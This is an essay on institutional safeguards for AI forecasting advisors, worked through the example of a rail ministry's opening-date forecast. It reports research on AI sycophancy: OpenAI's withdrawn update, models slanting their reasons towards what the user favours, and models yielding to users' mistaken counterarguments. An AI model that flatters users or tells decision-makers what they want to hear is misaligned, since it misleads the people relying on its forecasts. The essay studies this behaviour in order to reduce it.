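After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to give more weight to what its expert testers noticed. It said problems with a model's behaviour would be a reason to block a launch, even if trials with users went well. It also planned to let volunteers try new versions early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. These steps address what went wrong in April 2025, when the company had the testers' warning but no measurement to weigh against users' approval.

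The comparison by Conlon and Schwardmann included models behind the leading chatbots as of September 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among others. They still gave more reasons for whatever the user was leaning towards than against it, and the average imbalance had not fallen significantly since 2024. Developers may have prevented another failure as obvious as the one in April 2025, but they haven't removed this milder slant, which users are less likely to notice.

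Some of that slant may be appropriate. Someone leaning towards giving money to a stranger has revealed something about what they value, so an advisor can reasonably dwell on the reasons for giving. But a minister's hope for a June opening has no bearing on whether the tunnels will pass inspection. A rail ministry therefore can't use an average over 30 kinds of decision to judge how far its own advisor slants forecasts towards what the minister wants, and a developer's general test for sycophancy may not include construction forecasts either.

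OpenAI's most important promise is also the hardest to keep. A company loses little by blocking a launch that users dislike, so the promise matters only when users are enthusiastic and a few testers feel that something is off. The company itself then faces an unwelcome conclusion.

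## What rules should an institution set before an unwelcome answer arrives?

OpenAI promised to block bad launches when it had no popular launch to block, which made the promise easier to make. Lukas Finnveden gives a general reason to make such commitments early in the 2024 Forethought essay. People are more willing to support a new method of inquiry while they expect it to confirm their beliefs, and anyone who sincerely holds a belief will expect that. If they first learn that the method contradicts them, they may oppose it.

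Officials who think that 20% of lines open late, and that the advisor is right 85% of the time, expect it to report "late" for 29 lines in 100. A rule that holds them accountable for rejecting those reports seems like a small burden. But if 60% of lines really open late, the advisor will report "late" for 57 in 100, about twice as many as they expected, and the officials will already have agreed to the rule.

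Finnveden presents this as a plausible argument, without experimental evidence. It doesn't help with officials who privately expect bad news, or with those who dislike being scored at all, as some intelligence officials may have.

Leaders can also drop a rule that they or their predecessors agreed to. In September 2026, *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (HM Treasury, 2026), a letter to all British ministers, told them they may act despite high legal risk if they have a tenable legal argument. It also told them to stop consulting formally out of habit. The government argued that old procedures slow down the people voters elected to decide, and some procedures surely do. A future minister could say the same about rules on AI advice, so the ministry should at least ensure that any decision to drop them is public, as the British letter was.

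### Written orders to spend

Under a comply-or-explain rule, a decision-maker must follow advice or publish reasons for rejecting it. British ministers follow a similar rule when they spend public money. The permanent secretary, the top official in a department, answers personally to Parliament for its spending and checks that each plan is lawful, proper, feasible and good value for money. If the minister wants to pursue a plan that fails one of these tests, the official must ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction. The official then carries it out, and the minister takes responsibility. Since 2011, departments have been expected to publish these orders unless the matter is confidential, according to the government's collection of *Ministerial Directions*.

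In 2015 the transport secretary wanted companies bidding for two rail franchises in the north of England to invest in 120 new vehicles. *One direction*, by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, reports that the permanent secretary objected because the old trains could still carry paying passengers, so replacing them was poor value under Treasury rules. The minister answered that "uncomfortable and low quality" trains didn't fit the government's plans for the northern economy, and issued a direction ordering the department to proceed.

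The procedure suited this dispute because the minister could overrule the official without pretending that the official's calculations were wrong. British guidance on *Protection of the UK's national security through public procurement* divides the work in the same way, with ministers setting the objectives and officials judging whether the spending is a good use of resources to meet them.

Ministers issued 104 directions between 1990 and April 2024, about three a year. Either ministers seldom overrule their officials, or officials seldom object in writing. The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* (2016) supports the second explanation. The auditors found no directions for many major projects with clear value-for-money problems, including a payment scheme for farmers and a national IT programme for the health service. They also found that civil servants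 think standing up to ministers damages their careers. The threat of a direction may have stopped other bad plans before anyone objected in writing, but the auditors could not tell how often.

With an AI advisor, the objection doesn't have to depend on an official's courage. The ministry can set a rule in advance that if a forecast crosses a certain threshold and the minister still acts against it, the minister must sign a statement explaining why.

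Each direction attracts less attention when there are many. About a quarter of the 104 date from 2020 to 2022, when ministers were spending quickly because of the pandemic, and the Institute for Government warned that each might receive less scrutiny as a result. The Northern Ireland Audit Office counted 105 directions there since 1998, 69 of them issued after the start of April 2020. Some of those arose because Northern Ireland had no agreed budget, not because of the pandemic. If the rail ministry sets its thresholds so low that the minister has to sign a reason every week, people will soon stop reading the reasons.

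Ministers can also keep a direction secret. Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026) records a question about whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024. The Treasury replied that it doesn't publish that information.

Institutions that overrule advice rarely learn quickly who was right. In June 2015 ministers directed officials to pay the charity Kids Company against the officials' advice, and the charity closed that August. The Institute for Government thought it unusual for events to vindicate an objection so fast, partly because departments used to publish such directions late. Even the Kids Company direction was not published for 17 days.

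### The committee that the agency stops asking

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug. It can first ask a committee of outside experts to vote, usually in public, but it doesn't have to follow the vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's decisions. The agency followed 262 of them, or 88%. It was much more likely to depart from a vote against a new drug than from a vote in favour.

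| Committee's vote on a new drug | Number of votes | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 147 | 142 (97%) |
| Against | 60 | 20 (33%) |

Not all of those 20 approvals were overrides. One year after the vote, the FDA had approved only 8 of the 66 drugs a committee had voted against. Among those it eventually approved, the median wait was almost two years, long enough for new evidence to appear. The agency asked a committee to vote again on eight drugs. Six of them had lost the first vote, and all six won the second. Usually, though, it approved the drug without asking again, so nobody knows whether the experts would have changed their minds.

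An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, covered 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency departed from 22% of recommendations. In three-quarters of those cases, it was stricter than the committee. According to Daval and colleagues, that study followed each decision for only a year, which probably explains part of the difference, because a drug still awaiting approval after a year looks like a refusal. The ministry should therefore set the date for judging an override before it makes one.

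The 88% doesn't prove that the experts changed the agency's mind. Daval and colleagues point out that committees may predict what the agency was going to do, or that the agency may set up the meeting to favour the decision it wants. But an agency can harm its reputation by publicly overruling its advisors without a good enough reason, as the controversy over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab showed. The FDA approved the drug after a committee voted almost unanimously against it.

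An agency can avoid that embarrassment by not asking for advice. The FDA held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* reports that in 2010 and 2011 the FDA consulted a committee before approving more than half of the new drugs it approved, compared with 8% in 2020 and 6% in 2021. The agency must summarize its reasons in writing when it doesn't consult a committee, but this requirement did not prevent the decline.

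The motive is uncertain. A review of *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* concludes that the agency protects its reputation by not consulting its committees again before controversial reversals. Daval and colleagues also mention the cost of meetings, the pandemic and a greater reliance on internal reviews, but their counts can't distinguish between these explanations. The choice of experts can also be a problem. A 2025 Harvard Gazette interview, *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings*, describes newer, ad hoc panels on subjects the administration cares about, with apparent conflicts of interest.

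A ministry that only has to explain why it rejected a forecast can likewise avoid explaining itself by not requesting one. It should require a forecast for every project above a certain cost, on fixed dates, whether or not anyone wants one. A committee meeting takes months to arrange, but another forecast costs almost nothing, so the ministry could hardly cite expense as a reason to skip it.

### What to write down when overriding

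"The minister has considered the advice and decided to proceed" satisfies a duty to explain without explaining anything. A useful override record has to contain something that can later turn out to be wrong:

- the advisor's first forecast, and which version of the advisor made it,
- the officials' own estimate, written before they saw the forecast,
- the specific fact, value or doubt that justifies the override,
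- how far that reason should move the forecast, and
- the date on which somebody outside the project will score both estimates.

Naming the reason matters because successful overrides mostly seem to have rested on specific knowledge. The type of reason also determines how to judge it. If the minister cites a contractor's new night shift, the opening date gives some evidence about whether the shift mattered. If the minister accepts the forecast but cares more about a broken promise, the opening date can't show that that priority was a mistake.

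A few overrides reveal little about whether an official is usually right to override the advisor. An official who is right in only 35% of overrides still has about a 25% chance of being right in at least five of ten, but only about a 2% chance of being right in at least 25 of 50. A ministry that opens only a few rail lines will therefore have to pool its overrides on those lines with overrides on smaller projects, such as station repairs, to have enough cases, and sort them by type of reason.

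The institution also has to record the disagreements where officials gave way. Otherwise it would repeat the mistake of the Challenger teleconference, where people looked only at the flights with damage. An official who was right in 40% of the cases where they overrode the AI might have been right in 60% of the cases where they gave way, which would mean they were choosing the wrong moments to hold out.

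The easiest way to evade the record is to avoid needing an override. Officials who dislike an 80% forecast can change the assumptions until the software gives 60%, then send the minister the 60%, and the record will show that they agreed with the software. They should be free to correct the assumptions, but the record has to include the first forecast, the last one, and each change made between them.

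### The same checks for good news

If officials check only unwelcome conclusions, they leave the errors that favour the ministry in place. A rule of equal checking requires them to set the amount of checking before they know whether they like the answer. The amount can vary between forecasts, since expensive decisions and improbable claims deserve more.

British spending rules have moved in this direction. In 2016 the National Audit Office found that officials were supposed to write a formal assessment when they had concerns about a plan, but that few knew about the procedure or used it. Under current government guidance, they should routinely scrutinise significant plans, including plans to start or change major projects. The National Audit Office's *Accounting Officer assessments* (2022) describes the assessments as a way to help officials decide and to let Parliament examine the decision.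 A project's size is a better trigger than an official's concern, because a minister's displeasure can't change the size.

The rail ministry could go further and check the project file before it runs the forecast. An engineer who doesn't yet know the result has no reason to look harder at one certificate than another. Afterwards, the ministry could fully review a random sample of forecasts.

People can still evade the rule by calling a quick glance a check, or by asking the question again. Suppose the advisor's answers vary from run to run around 80%, typically by about five points. The lowest of 20 answers will average about 71%, below the 75% at which the ministry should move its public date. An official could report that forecast, which the advisor really gave, and still mislead the minister. Fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting the median prevents this.

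### A second model

If a second advisor gives the same warning, the ministry should usually become more confident in it, but how much more depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the ministry starts at 20% and each advisor is right 85% of the time. The correlation formula from the discussion of overrides gives these results when both report "late":

| Correlation between the advisors' errors | Chance that the line opens late |
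|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 89% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 1 (always wrong together) | 59% |

In the bottom row, the second warning adds nothing to the first. If the second advisor is equally good but reports "on time", the two reports cancel out and the chance returns to 20%.

The CSIS audit and the comparison by Conlon and Schwardmann both found that models from different developers can share a slant, so a second model might repeat the first one's slant instead of exposing it. The National Hurricane Center knows from past storms that its AI models err differently from the physics-based ones. The ministry can check whether its two advisors also err differently by running both on finished projects and counting how often both were wrong about the same project.

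Some proposals give the second model a more political role. Finnveden suggests that groups with different affiliations could train their own truth-seeking AI systems and see whether the answers converge. If the opposition's advisor also forecast a late opening, the minister would find it hard to call the forecast partisan. In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) proposes that AI advisors to elected assemblies debate each other and offer dissenting opinions. A debate could reveal a fact that one advisor had missed, though listeners may also favor the more persuasive side. The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't test the proposal.

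A minister can abuse a second model by consulting it only after bad news. Even if the first warning is correct, an independent advisor that is right 85% of the time has a 15% chance of contradicting it. A minister who asks three such advisors has a 39% chance of finding at least one that disagrees. The ministry should choose the second model beforehand, run it on welcome forecasts too, and keep its answers even when they are inconvenient.

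### Asking without giving the answer away

The best direct evidence for any of these rules concerns how people phrase their questions. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable subjects, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements. Some statements were plain claims, some began with words like "I believe" or "I am convinced", and some attributed the view to "the user". Half affirmed the claim and half denied it. Together, the questions and statements made 440 prompts with closely matched content.

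The researchers gave the prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two AI graders then scored each reply from 0 to 15 for sycophancy, counting signs such as flattery and excessive agreement. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, and statements scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points on that scale. Sycophancy rose as the user sounded more certain, and it was somewhat higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

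Dubois and colleagues then tested ways to reduce it. The estimates below come from their statistical model, and lower numbers mean less sycophancy.

| What happened to the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The model answered it directly | 1.13 |
| The model had instructions not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model first turned it into a question | 0.16 |
| A separate model turned it into a question | −0.55 |

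Turning the statement into a question worked better than telling the model not to flatter, and it worked best when the answering model never saw the original statement. A ministry official can easily do this by replacing "We are confident that the line will open in June" with "What is the chance that the line opens to passengers after 30 June?"

The UK AI Security Institute cautions in its own summary of *Ask Don't Tell* that the prompts were synthetic, each conversation had only one turn, and the questions had no clearly correct answer. The study therefore shows that asking questions reduces signs of sycophancy, but it doesn't show that doing so makes forecasts more accurate. Two of the models that wrote the replies also graded them, and they differed considerably in how harshly they scored. Newer models were less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so the benefit may be smaller today.

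Phrasing a request as a question won't protect the ministry if the question reveals what the minister hopes to hear, as "How can we show that the line will open in June?" does. The promise may also be somewhere in the project file, which is why the earlier test varied the file. Removing the promise can occasionally make the answer less accurate, since a public deadline may put real pressure on the contractor. If officials think it does, they can state the contractor's deadline and leave out what the minister wants.

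The conversation after the first answer is another weak point. Kim and Khashabi, cited by Dubois and colleagues, found that models readily gave in to users' counterarguments even when the reasoning was wrong. An official who replies "Are you sure? The contractor seems confident" may get a lower figure without supplying any real evidence. The ministry should ask again only when it has new facts to add to the file, and it should then put the original question in a fresh session.

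### Who buys the advisor and who rates it

The rail directorate shouldn't choose, rate or renew an advisor whose main job is to forecast the directorate's delays. Otherwise the developer would have the same motive to agree as the yes-men in the economic models. Similarly, the National Audit Office listed ministers' growing wish to help choose permanent secretaries among the developments that made it harder for those officials to object to spending.

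Another office, such as the finance department or an internal auditor, could buy the rail advisor and judge it by its scores. That office would still need the directorate to report outdated files and unclear answers. But it should ignore complaints that amount to disliking the forecast, and look for factual mistakes in welcome forecasts too. Otherwise nearly all the corrections that reach the developer will be to unwelcome forecasts.

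Buyers often can't judge such tools themselves. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests that organisations with fewer resources but better incentives could evaluate them publicly, which costs less than building them. It also warns that a mediocre tool can win people's trust early and then be hard to displace, particularly if it recommends itself. A ministry that has scored only one advisor for five years will find it difficult to switch, because no competitor will have a comparable record. Running a second model throughout also makes switching easier.

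The developer shouldn't learn which forecasts the minister accepted, because acceptance reflects the minister's agreement as well as the forecast's accuracy. The contract can forbid training on officials' ratings and on whether they followed the advice, much as the June draft of the US purchasing clause banned training on government data. If the ministry wants the advisor to improve, it could release the forecasts with their outcomes once those are known. It should mark cases where its own decision, such as postponing an opening, probably changed the outcome.

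OpenAI's withdrawn update is evidence that ratings can affect a model's behaviour, but no similar case shows that a separate purchasing office would keep an advisor's answers honest. The separation is also easy to get around. A director who may not rate the advisor can still talk to the person who does, and a developer that knows its customer can change the system prompt without training the model. The buyer should therefore repeat the test with different versions of the file after each update.

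### Human oversight in law

The European Union's AI Act mainly addresses the opposite danger, that people will defer too much to AI. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

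These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says an amendment moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI built into products such as lifts and toys, the date is 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include both articles.

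SCL's list of high-risk areas includes employment, education, migration and critical infrastructure. A ministry that used AI to rank job applicants would normally come under the rules. Software that forecasts when a railway will open probably wouldn't, because the infrastructure category covers systems used as safety components.

In the United States, the federal budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to document minimum practices, including human oversight suited to the use, training for the staff involved and, where practicable, a fail-safe. They must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. As in Europe, a forecast of an opening date would probably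 fall outside the rules.

A common objection to human review is that the reviewer may change nothing. Suppose an advisor makes 100 recommendations and 15 are wrong. A reviewer who approves them all leaves all 15 errors in place. One who rejects ten at random, perhaps to look independent, removes one or two errors on average and adds eight or nine. An institution therefore can't tell whether a reviewer helped from a log that shows only approvals and refusals.

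Some reviewers notice mistakes, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did, but the skin specialists sometimes accepted the AI's mistakes. The rail ministry can test its reviewers by planting mistakes, such as a swapped completion date, in some old project files. If the reviewers catch only 2 of 20, the ministry can't rely on them to check the AI's work.

Article 14 also does little to address unwelcome conclusions. It ensures that someone can disregard the advisor but doesn't require that person to give a good reason, so a minister could reject every unwelcome forecast and still comply.

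### Tested on AI, or borrowed from elsewhere

Some of these rules have support from experiments with AI, while others rely on how people treat human advice.

| Rule | Main support | Evidence from AI advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on rules early | Finnveden's argument | None |
| Comply or explain | Ministerial directions and FDA votes | None |
| Record and score overrides | Studies of which overrides succeed | Some, but on overrides and not on records |
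| Check good and bad news equally | Arithmetic and an economic model | None |
| Use a second model | Hurricane forecasts and the mathematics of shared errors | Some |
| Ask neutral questions | Experiment by Dubois and colleagues | Yes, though not on forecasts |
| Separate buyers and raters from users | Economic models and OpenAI's account of its update | Some, on ratings only |
| Give a human the power to override | Studies of hotline workers and doctors | Yes, with mixed results |

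The analogy with human advice is strongest for rules meant to restrain the minister, because publishing a weak excuse is embarrassing whether the advice came from an economist or from software. The analogy is weaker for rules that depend on the advisor. A committee can complain to a newspaper when a minister ignores it, but an AI advisor normally can't, so the ministry has to give that job to a person.

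### The rail ministry follows its rules

In January, six months before the promised opening, the ministry knows that the minister wants June but hasn't yet run the forecast. The finance department writes the question: "If the June date stays in place, what is the chance that the line opens to passengers after 30 June?" The question specifies that the June date stays because a later date could slow the contractor down. The ministry also decides that it will book replacement buses if the chance is above 25% and move the public date if it is above 75%. The minister may depart from either threshold only by publishing a reason.

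An engineer checks the file, which contains the contractor's reports and the inspection records but none of the minister's speeches. The officials write down their own estimate of 20%, then the share of comparable lines that opened late, which is 60%. The gap between the two figures should already make them uneasy.

An analyst in the finance department asks the advisor the question in five separate sessions. The answers are 76%, 79%, 80%, 82% and 85%, so the analyst records the median of 80% and keeps all five. The second model, which the ministry chose last year, gives 72%. The ministry had decided to investigate any gap of more than 15 points, and this gap is 8 points.

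The rail directorate now objects that the contractor has added a night shift and that one of the two missing tunnel certificates has arrived. Both are factual claims, so they go into the file once the engineer confirms them. The analyst then runs the same question five more times in fresh sessions, and the median falls to 77%. The head of the directorate still feels that the project is healthier than that. A site visit turns up nothing more, so the forecast stays at 77%.

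The ministry books the buses, since at 77% the contract should gain about £2.1 million on average.

Whether to move the public date is a harder decision. By the ministry's figures, moving it costs £3 million and saves an average of £3.08 million, so the rule narrowly favours moving it. The minister thinks a broken promise would hurt local businesses more than the officials assumed and puts the cost at £3.5 million. On that figure, moving the date would lose an average of £0.42 million. The minister keeps the June date and signs an override record, accepting the forecast's 77% and giving the £3.5 million estimate as the reason. The ministry publishes the record and the forecast within a week, so critics can dispute the estimate and passengers know they may need the bus.

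On 30 June the finance department scores the forecasts. If the line hasn't opened, the advisor's final forecast gets a Brier score of 0.05 and the officials' estimate gets 0.64. If it has opened, the advisor gets 0.59 and the officials get 0.04. The department pools the result with those from the ministry's other projects, because one railway line isn't enough to show who forecasts better. The minister's £3.5 million isn't scored, but it stays on file for the next railway line.

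The developer receives the outcome in July and never learns whether the minister liked the forecast. The ministry has also moved the developer's contract renewal from March to September so that it can take the score into account.
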